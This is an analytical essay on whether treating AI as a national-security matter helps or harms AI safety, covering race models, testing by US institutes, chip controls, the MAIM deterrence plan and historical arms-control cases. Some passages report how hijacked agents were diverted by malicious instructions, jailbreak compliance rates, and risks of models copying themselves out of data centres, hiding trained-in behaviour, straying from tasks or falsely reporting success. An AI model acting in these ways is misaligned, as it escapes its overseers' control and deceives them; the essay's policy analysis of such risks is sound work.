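- A disaster is equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A smaller accident might fall mostly on the team that caused it, and would then deter recklessness.
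- Nobody can enforce an agreement between the teams.

Later models differ on whether fear of disaster can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it can't. If a catastrophe would harm every player equally, the harm cancels out of their calculations, however large it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that continuously adjust their speed, finds that it sometimes can. The firms race when the hazard is low. At intermediate levels, racing and slowing down together are both stable, and at high levels only slowing down is. The difference probably comes from whether a firm that slows down makes a disaster less likely or only lets its rival cause it.

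The finding about information is also in dispute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The 2013 model is useful for explaining how well-meaning teams can end up in danger, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### When the standard changes its meaning

A standard can also weaken without anyone announcing a lower number. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and use "safety" as engineers of reactors and aircraft do.

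Their account begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped found formal risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy the engineer should estimate the risk and the public, through its institutions, should decide how much to accept.

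Engineers turn a decision like that into a threshold for a particular system. In the lowest of four standard classes, a protective system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and in the highest, between 0.001% and 0.01%. The builder then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold in its specific setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have kept this vocabulary but stripped it of its meaning. No public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, so the companies decide, and they justify generous limits by pointing to a race with China and to speculative existential risks. A safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody else has set, but Google DeepMind uses one to help set the target in its safety framework. Developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe"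 without defining the term or giving a probability. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it now often means prompting a model to see if it says something harmful.

Khlaaf and Myers West would want to know how often the flaw-finding model may enter the wrong network when a particular unit uses it on a particular kind of mission. They could not learn this from a general score for hacking ability, just as a regulator could not certify "vehicles" without knowing whether they fly. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. The task force chose general tests of capability over the military's established methods, and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

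Khlaaf and Myers West expect the military to be harmed first. Officers may trust a system because its paperwork uses familiar terms, and commercial models give an enemy new ways to corrupt data or gain access. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that such models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Civilians may suffer later, because military and civilian safety standards borrow from each other. Khlaaf and Myers West even find the change in the meaning of "safety" in Vice President Vance's Paris speech. After his line about hand-wringing over safety, he called for reliable power plants, which are reliable because of safety engineering.

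This argument is strong for any system with a defined job. It is weaker as evidence of displacement, because Task Force Lima was a new programme that never adopted the old standard, and Khlaaf and Myers West do not show that security aims were the reason. They also blame the "AI safety" movement itself, so part of their complaint is that one idea of safety has pushed out another.

Later test results count against their dismissal of capability tests as speculative. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes reported that the Chinese model, told to attack a small and weakly defended simulated company network, completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The most capable models did so in six or seven. A general-purpose model has this capability whoever uses it, and an analysis confined to one approved use would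 miss it.

### One evaluation, two purposes

CAISI's work on Chinese models shows how hard it can be to separate security aims from safety aims. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports some results that matter to anyone who builds on these models. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's guardrails, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

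The report's other results concern market position and politics. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

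The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost entirely about capability and price, and NIST reported no hijacking or jailbreak results. The measurement itself looks careful. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. It also reported a result that favored the Chinese model, which was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

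The difference between the two purposes is clearest in the cyber results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult hacking problems, and DeepSeek V4 solved about 32%. This is good news for someone concerned with the American lead, but for someone concerned with misuse, it makes the American model the more dangerous of the two. However, DeepSeek's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and remove its guardrails, and nobody can recall it.

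If safety were CAISI's only aim, its testers would probably evaluate American models in their own right instead of using them as a yardstick, since an accident does the same damage whichever country the model comes from. They would leave out prices, downloads and how many months one country's models lag behind the other's. They would still measure dangerous abilities, but would also test whether an agent, with no attacker involved, deletes the wrong files, strays outside its task or reports success when it has failed. None of the main findings about DeepSeek concerns that kind of malfunction. Testers would also tell the developer what to fix, and then test again.

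This is still weak evidence of displacement, because it doesn't show that CAISI once ran such tests on these models and stopped. CAISI also resumed its tests of safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published that July, tested the model's resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks and found it possibly better than that of other open Chinese models.

The risk to safety comes more from the duties that accompany these tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that sets out the renamed centre's duties, assigns it both risk tests and reports on international competition, as the Action Plan did. The centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its staff may therefore find a danger in an American model while arguing abroad that rules for American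 models are unnecessary.

Competition can also protect safety work, because national advantage can be an argument for openness. When Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing, one of his reasons was that its reports had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. Outside researchers need those reports for their own purposes.

### Chips

Washington's restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China could also either help or hurt safety. In the race model, they could make everyone safer. If the restrictions widen the leader's margin from 0.1 to 0.3 and enmity stays at 0.6, the winner's safety rises from about 0.17 to 0.5. But the restrictions may make the rivals more hostile. If they raise enmity from 0.2 to 0.6 while widening the margin by the same amount, the winner's safety stays at 0.5, because 0.1 divided by 0.2 equals 0.3 divided by 0.6. A wider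 margin also gives the leader time to be careful, but the leader may use that time to build something more powerful instead.

Abiri doubts that the controls delay Chinese AI development much. DeepSeek used export-restricted chips to train a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best. The training reportedly cost $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though the full cost of development was probably much higher. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found no sign that the controls had hurt innovation and some sign that affected firms spent more on research. Because the study covers chip companies, it is poor evidence of what Chinese AI developers could have done with more chips.

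By the summer of 2026, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 found software flaws about as well as one of America's most restricted models. He called this exactly what the controls were supposed to prevent. NIST rated the model's cyber abilities as about equal to those of an American model released four months earlier. So the controls have not kept such abilities out of China, but nobody knows how long China's lag would have been without them.

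If safety were the only aim, officials would decide who can buy chips based on how carefully each buyer works. A laboratory in Beijing that accepted inspections and limits on dangerous training runs could buy them, and one in California that refused could not. Even a policy aimed only at security would need to inspect buyers to some extent, since thieves and smugglers also operate in the United States. But a rule based on the buyer's country protects the American lead whether or not American developers are careful.

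### If the race is real

An obvious objection is that China really is close behind. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese company Z.ai claimed its latest model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. This objection weakens the argument of Khlaaf and Myers West, who write of a "purported" arms race. It is less of a problem for Abiri, who accepts the rivalry and asks whether dropping safeguards helps.

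The race model itself gives the reply some support. When the stronger team cut its safety to 0.69, it left a 31% chance of disaster. If it had insisted on 0.75, it would have lost to a team at 0.6, and the chance would have been 40%. A careful leader may therefore reduce the risk of disaster by giving up a little safety to stay ahead of a careless rival. The trouble starts when the rival cuts its own safety in response. A government that makes this argument needs some evidence that its rival is less careful, and a reason to think the cuts will stop.

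The evidence on carefulness is mixed. DeepSeek's 94% is a poor result. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The theoretical model doesn't predict that from a team that is behind, although two weeks is a short delay compared with a gap of months.

Some supporters of racing say that the winner can use its lead to do safety research, much of it done by AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing leaves less time for this research. If progress doubles in speed, each generation of AI has half as long to work on safety before a more capable one replaces it. A racer could make up some of the loss by giving safety research a larger share of its computing power, but computing power is hard to spare in a close race.

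A real race also does not make an unreliable weapon reliable. Starr worked out his limits during a nuclear arms race, after helping to build one of the bombs.

### Would companies do this anyway?

Commercial pressure might lower standards even without government involvement. The teams in the race model don't have to be countries. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a similar race among private and public developers, in which those who follow safety procedures spend more and move more slowly than those who don't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. Ending the rivalry between countries would not remove the first two, or the contest between companies. OpenAI and Google would probably have opposed a patchwork of US state laws even if China had no AI industry, so their letters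 can't show that security was the cause.

Rivalry between states makes it harder to stop developers from cutting corners. A government can impose the same rule on all the companies in its country, so that none loses ground to the others, but no government can do that for American and Chinese developers together. Once politicians accept that the contest is with China, they can argue that even a rule that binds every American company equally helps China. Senator Ted Cruz made roughly this argument in 2025, when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

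Legislators do not always accept this argument. In the same year, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that without one the United States would lose the race to China. The House passed the moratorium as part of a larger bill, but the moratorium did not become law.

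## The case that security gives safety its force

Safety advocates have worried about frontier models for years but have had very little power over the companies that make them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to manage risks, hold themselves accountable and be open with governments. No official could make them keep these promises. People who favour a security-led approach think the state can compel companies to manage these risks, and that in the United States it will probably do so only for national security reasons.

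### What the state can add

Companies know their models better than officials do, but know less about who might misuse them. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University centre, recommends that the government share intelligence and security expertise with developers. The makers of the flaw-finding model can test it only on attacks they have thought of. An intelligence service may know which software a hostile state has been studying, and could tell them to start with that software.

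The Washington defence and security think tank CNAS (2025) adds that companies have no commercial reason to manage risks to the national interest. It expects voluntary information-sharing to work less well as companies have more to lose by being open. This is a fairly ordinary argument for regulation, but defence officials are used to hearing from CNAS.

Security law can also work fast. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. CAISI, which tests models by agreement, has no comparable power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) doesn't treat the 18-day shutdown as a success, because the United States still has no trusted, standard process for judging such risks. LawAI, a legal research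 institute, calls the episode a de facto licensing regime and thinks a federal law is urgent. The June executive order on cyber assessments and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September may be further signs that security arguments persuade this administration.

A security argument also reaches politicians who dislike regulation. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes countering China in AI as a rare point of agreement between Republicans and Democrats. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the group Public First Action set out to support Republicans who had backed limits on AI, including Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

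But people can agree that there is a race and still disagree about what to do. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) traces Senator Cruz's warnings about Chinese AI to a 2016 hearing, and by 2025 he was citing the rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate. Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the security pitch to conservatives was easier in 2023, before politicians had formed views on AI safety.

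Funding for model testing is also less certain than it looks, because the testers don't control the large security budgets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to require companies to pass an assessment before they release a frontier model. The rule would work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. But there are only about five frontier developers, so the institute thinks government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

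### Conservatives who want testing

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes one of the fullest versions of the argument in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism", which he says would have overregulated AI. But like safety advocates, he wants federal agencies to test frontier models independently, hire people who understand them and keep track of what they can do.

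One of his practical reasons is that defenders have little time to prepare. Nobody can predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, and he says open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average. NIST estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, but either figure would justify testing early. He also thinks no major AI company could stop a capable state from stealing its best model.

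Other parts of his plan concern national advantage. He wants faster government adoption of AI, fewer rules on building AI infrastructure, and a "toolkit" for tracking and possibly disabling dangerous foreign projects.

In *The Real AI Risk Isn't Regulation, It's Strategic Blindness*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, Schweickhardt (2026) wants the government to review only the most consequential models. He calls it disingenuous to describe any review as the first step towards a crackdown. He thinks the administration can have both American leadership and basic security. Readers who would ignore a proposal for a safety regulator might well accept his, although testers could end up doing much the same work under either proposal.

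Safety campaigners have also moved towards the language of security. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) was written by an employee of the Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan group that campaigns for federal and state AI safety laws. The security approach can reduce openness. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that more than two dozen safety advocates from the left and right have asked the administration to release information about its voluntary AI security framework.

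### Where the risks overlap

The security-led approach is most useful where the same dangerous ability could cause harm through either an attacker or an accident. It is also especially useful against theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model.

| Risk | With an adversary | Without one | Work that helps with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A criminal points the flaw-finding model at a hospital | The model strays into a hospital's network during a test of another company | Measuring how well it breaks in; limiting what it can reach |
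| Biological weapons | A terrorist gets help making a pathogen | A laboratory follows a model's advice and makes a virus more dangerous than it intended | Testing the model's biological abilities; screening DNA orders |
| Escape of model weights | A foreign service steals them | An employee publishes them by mistake, or a model copies itself elsewhere | Controlling access; restricting what leaves the data centre |
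| Hidden behaviour | An intruder plants it during training | Training produces it and nobody notices | Keeping records of training; searching models for such behaviour |

Hidden behaviour is perhaps the best example. Mahmood warns that adversaries can probably insert malicious behaviour into American models without anyone detecting it. An investigator who found the flaw-finding model sending data to a strange address would not know at first whether a foreign service had caused this or the training had gone wrong. A security agency that wanted to catch saboteurs would therefore have to fund methods that also find accidental faults.

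Some national security researchers already include accidents in their subject. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project lists future misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and loss of control alongside cyber operations and biological weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the most ambitious plan to use security for the sake of safety. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a data company with a defence contract. The paper proposes to manage superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, through deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

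*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning behind deterrence. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that could disable its rivals' nuclear forces, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure them. The most likely route to that monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months could then become permanent. Rivals who saw this coming would want to stop it by force, and probably could, because frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are hard to hide or put underground.

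*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, so none makes one. Sabotage would start with covert interference in a training run and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To make the standoff less volatile, governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, agree on inspections and build data centres far from towns. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to attack before a rival finishes its project, rather than to retaliate after being attacked.

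Under nonproliferation, governments would keep advanced chips and dangerous abilities away from terrorists. Competitiveness means strengthening a country's economy and armed forces through AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument, urges the United States to design and manufacture more chips at home.

Only some of these measures would prevent accidents. Deterring a recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, would do so because such systems could easily escape control. Inspections would help if they covered how well developers control their systems as well as how many chips they have. Nonproliferation mainly prevents misuse, though it also keeps powerful models from some careless users. Competitiveness affects who leads in AI, but building chip factories in America does not keep American models within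 their limits.

The plan's goals of deterrence and nonproliferation also conflict over security. For deterrence to work, rival projects have to stay visible and vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that other states might see as a drastic escalation. But if foreign agents can enter a data centre to spoil a training run, they can probably also steal the model. Mahmood wants American AI protected from both theft and sabotage, which would be sensible for nonproliferation but would weaken MAIM.

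### Would the threat work?

The idea of enforcing AI limits with force was familiar to safety advocates. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Still, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds that the scheme falls short of what deterrence requires:

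1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The other side can see when someone crosses it.
3. It can explain in advance where the line is.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds the likely gain.
7. The state it wants to deter responds to costs and benefits.

The sixth condition is especially difficult, and some simple algebra shows why. Let $G$ be what a state gains if it gets superintelligence first, $C$ the value of the project it stands to lose, and $q$ the probability that sabotage succeeds. A state that gives up its project loses $C$. One that races expects $(1-q)G - qC$. Racing is better if

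$$(1-q)G - qC > -C, \quad \text{which means} \quad (1-q)(G+C) > 0.$$

That is true unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, made this objection in words: stopping costs a state about as much as being attacked, so it might as well carry on. To deter it, rivals would have to add a punishment $P$. They could inflict it only if the sabotage worked, since a state that won the race would be beyond their reach. Deterrence then requires

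$$qP > (1-q)(G+C).$$

If sabotage works half the time, the punishment must be worse than losing the project and the hoped-for gain combined. MIRI similarly concludes that MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets outside AI, which are more likely to lead to war.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would succeed very often. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can return to a saved copy of a model if someone interferes with its training. In war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects without stopping either, although these were only a few simulated conflicts.

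Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful without stopping every project. If rivals threaten to sabotage only an intelligence recursion, a state can give up that method and keep the rest of its AI industry. The loss from stopping might then be a tenth of $C$. With $G$ equal to $C$ and an 80% chance of sabotage, racing has an expected value of $-0.6C$, so stopping is better. But if $G$ is ten times $C$, racing is worth $1.2C$ and the threat again fails to deter. Since Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence could bring total domination, they can hardly assume that $G$ is small. Fear of accidents would help their argument, because a state that expects to lose control of its own system has less to gain from building it.

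Other critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while gradual progress in AI has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence. Officials might also miss a real breakthrough. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed.

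Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that unspecified threshold by taking down the US power grid.

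Wildeford and Delaney draw the opposite lesson from that policy. China might not dare to attack an American data centre if the United States could respond with nuclear weapons, so its threat of sabotage would not be credible. Vague deterrence works for the power grid, but it deters the kind of attack that MAIM depends on.

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that their critics are mostly objecting to the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without MAIM. That is fair if governments expect one side to gain a sudden, overwhelming lead. Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, doubts that such a lead is likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, and sees little sign that Washington or Beijing thinks otherwise. He fears MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

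Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both invest in stronger infrastructure, disaster recovery, and research on alignment and control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to an all-out race. Mazarr's plan is probably better for safety than MAIM. He expects some early dangers to come from models that cause harm without being told to, and a hospital that can keep working during a cyberattack can also keep working when its own software fails.

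### When there is no adversary

The argument from security is weakest when a country's own model does harm that nobody intended, because there is no foreign intelligence service to expose or criminal to arrest. Software that recommends medical treatment, for example, might be less accurate for some patients than for others.

Mahmood's strategy shows how a plan can omit such problems even when its author knows about them. He warns that the potential for large-scale malfunction will grow as AI agents do more important work. Yet his list of actions covers thieves, foreign projects, cyber crises and bioweapons, but not malfunction. The independent testing he proposes could include malfunction, but a busy agency might never test for it.

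An agency may also have reasons not to look for defects. If it wants to use the flaw-finding model, a serious defect would be unwelcome, and publishing it could help an enemy. Its staff have spent their careers studying hostile people, and their superiors will judge them by the attacks they prevent, so they may never see a fault that does a little harm to each of a million people as a matter of national security.

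Loss of control is more likely to get security agencies' attention. They already worry about employees who misuse their access, and they could treat an AI agent with access to secret systems in a similar way. They would also care about a rival's accident if the damage could cross borders. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would have good reason to fear its attempt at an intelligence recursion.

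*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a more general reason to care about accidents. Jackson thinks countries should compete on AI's long-term benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to failures, it ends up behind a country that gains 80 and loses 10. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which complex technological systems will sometimes fail however careful people are. According to RAND's summary of the paper, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI overtake the winner later. This makes safety part of national advantage, but only for accidents large enough to affect the national total.

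Supporters of the security-led approach can also reply that its methods guard against accidents as well as attacks. Restrictions on what leaves a data centre can stop both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Logs that reveal an intruder may also reveal an agent that has strayed from its task. An agency that has built an isolated test network, hired specialists and obtained access to the flaw-finding model already has most of what it needs to check for malfunction. This argument has some support from the example of Britain's AISI, which continued its safety research after its change of name.

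Testing for accidents is still a separate job from testing for attacks, because it requires watching the model do ordinary work. The same staff could do both on the same computers, but someone has to ask them to test for accidents and give them time to do it.

Some harms have too little to do with security work for even this to help. Skill at tracing hackers is little help in finding out whether a hiring program penalizes women, and an agency whose job is to protect the country from its enemies has little reason to check.

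## The case that it matters whose security is meant

A third position is that treating AI as a threat to survival can help or harm safety, depending on whose survival people have in mind. Politicians who present AI as a danger to humanity have a reason to want every developer to be careful, including foreign ones, while those who present it as a danger to the nation have a reason to want their own developers to finish first.

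Suppose a minister warns parliament about the flaw-finding model. If the warning is that a hostile state could use it to black out the country, the obvious response is to build a better model and keep the test results secret. If the warning is that such models could black out anyone's country and nobody can reliably control them, it makes more sense to share the results, perhaps even with the hostile state. Both warnings may be true. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* recommends asking "Security for whom?" of any such claim.

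In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, how much safety teams give up depends partly on enmity, meaning how much each team minds a rival winning safely. A government that cares only about humanity's survival doesn't mind this, so it has no reason to give up any safety to win. Most governments presumably mind to some degree. The third position is in effect that the way leaders describe the danger can raise or lower enmity.

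### Security on a larger scale

Theorists of securitization at first wrote mostly about states and nations. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, call this the middle level of world politics. Countries can easily portray each other as threats, while a speaker who warns of a danger to the whole world has trouble finding an audience. But Buzan and Wæver think earlier work missed much of what lies between the state and the whole world. They use "macrosecuritization" for securitization on behalf of a group larger than a state.

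During the Cold War, for example, American leaders claimed to defend the free world and Soviet leaders claimed to defend socialism, and each side treated local conflicts, such as the Greek civil war, as part of one struggle. Anti-nuclear campaigners claimed instead that nuclear weapons threatened everybody, whoever owned them. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book about China's place in such debates, covers appeals on behalf of humanity, civilization and nature.

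A threat can therefore extend beyond one country and still concern only one side. An American official who says the democracies must stay ahead of China in AI is speaking for more than the United States, but this does not reduce enmity between the two sides. The third position works only if the group in danger includes the rival.

### Why great powers rarely act for humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so rarely mobilise against threats to humankind. He died in 2023, soon after completing it. A tribute on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the dissertation's abstract.

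Sears studied three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. He uses "macrosecuritization failure" to mean that states do not take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. This is a demanding standard for avoiding failure, since a joint declaration that a danger exists would not meet it.

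In his explanation, no world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear two accounts of the same danger, one about humanity and one about the nation. Which of them prevails depends on three things:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how powerful the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what they want;
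- what political leaders believe about the threat.

When these favour the national account, Sears writes, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". His abstract links this to the growing rivalry between the United States and China, which on his theory makes it harder for them to treat AI as a common danger. After he finished writing, both countries signed a warning of catastrophic harm at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. This shows that governments could still take the humanity account into consideration, although signing a warning is not extraordinary action.

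Three cases can't establish much about three explanatory variables, because several combinations of the variables would fit the cases equally well. It is also hard to tell whether leaders compete because they think in national terms or talk in national terms because they are already competing.

### The atomic control plan of 1946

In January 1946 the new United Nations created a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons. The American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to prepare its position. Acheson's advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought a ban policed by inspectors would fail. A plant that produces fuel for power stations can also produce material for bombs, so the inspectors would have to guess what each government intended.

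They proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Governments could still use atomic energy in less dangerous ways. Any dangerous plant a government built itself would be a violation, whatever its purpose, and other countries would have time to respond before the plant produced a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a revised plan to the commission in June. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with his speech, in which he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch had added penalties for violators and wanted to stop countries from using their Security Council vetoes to escape them. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had,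 but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would work out the controls later, and the veto would stay.

Either order left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were building. They were building a bomb, which Stalin had made an urgent priority the previous August. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the negotiations. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union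 could block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949.

Sears's three conditions fit this history fairly well. The distribution of power was unstable because the American monopoly was temporary and both governments knew it. At home, many atomic scientists campaigned for international control, but that summer Congress passed a law that created the US Atomic Energy Commission and restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with allies. As for the leaders' beliefs, Truman told Baruch not to give up the American weapon without being sure that others could not arm, and Stalin wanted a bomb of his own.

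The case also shows the limits of appealing to humanity as a whole. Baruch made that appeal about as forcefully as anyone could, but Soviet officials still saw a plan to preserve the American lead. A better speech would not have resolved the disagreement, which was about who would have to trust whom first. Different terms might have helped, but Stalin seems unlikely to have accepted foreign control of Soviet uranium on any terms.

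Failure may also be hard to reverse. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses nuclear weapons to explain how states adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then become locked into it. Lewis-Jones argues that deterrence has become a routine that gives states a sense of security in their dealings with each other without removing the danger. If AI follows this pattern, governments will find it easier to agree on limits before their armed forces and economies depend on the systems being limited.

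### A treaty that states did sign

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest contrast among Sears's cases. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. Its preamble states that they acted "for the sake of all mankind". The convention looks like a success by Sears's standard, because the great powers agreed to give up an entire class of weapon.

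But the United States also gave up little by renouncing germ weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that poorer countries might acquire them. Renunciation therefore made sense on both the national account and the humanity account. The treaty also had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly went on to expand its programme. So the contrast between 1946 and 1972 gives some support to Sears, but it equally supports the simpler explanation that great powers act for humanity when they don't have to give up much.

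This matters for AI because a frontier model is far more useful to a state than anthrax is. Sears's theory and the simpler explanation would both predict that limits on the most valuable systems will be hard to agree on, and that limits on uses nobody much wants will be easier.

### AI diplomacy after Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that was addressed to all people, but was mainly about sharing the benefits, not surviving a danger. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain and the United States would not sign. One of Britain's complaints was that the text did not deal adequately with national security. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 took "People, Planet and Progress" as its themes, which also concern everyone but don't present AI as a threat to anyone's survival. According to the third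 position, no longer presenting AI as a threat to survival removes the pressure to race, but also the argument for exceptional safety measures.

The network of safety institutes changed in a similar way. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission but not China, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In their mission statement, the members described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). A year later the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted that the new name left out "safety".

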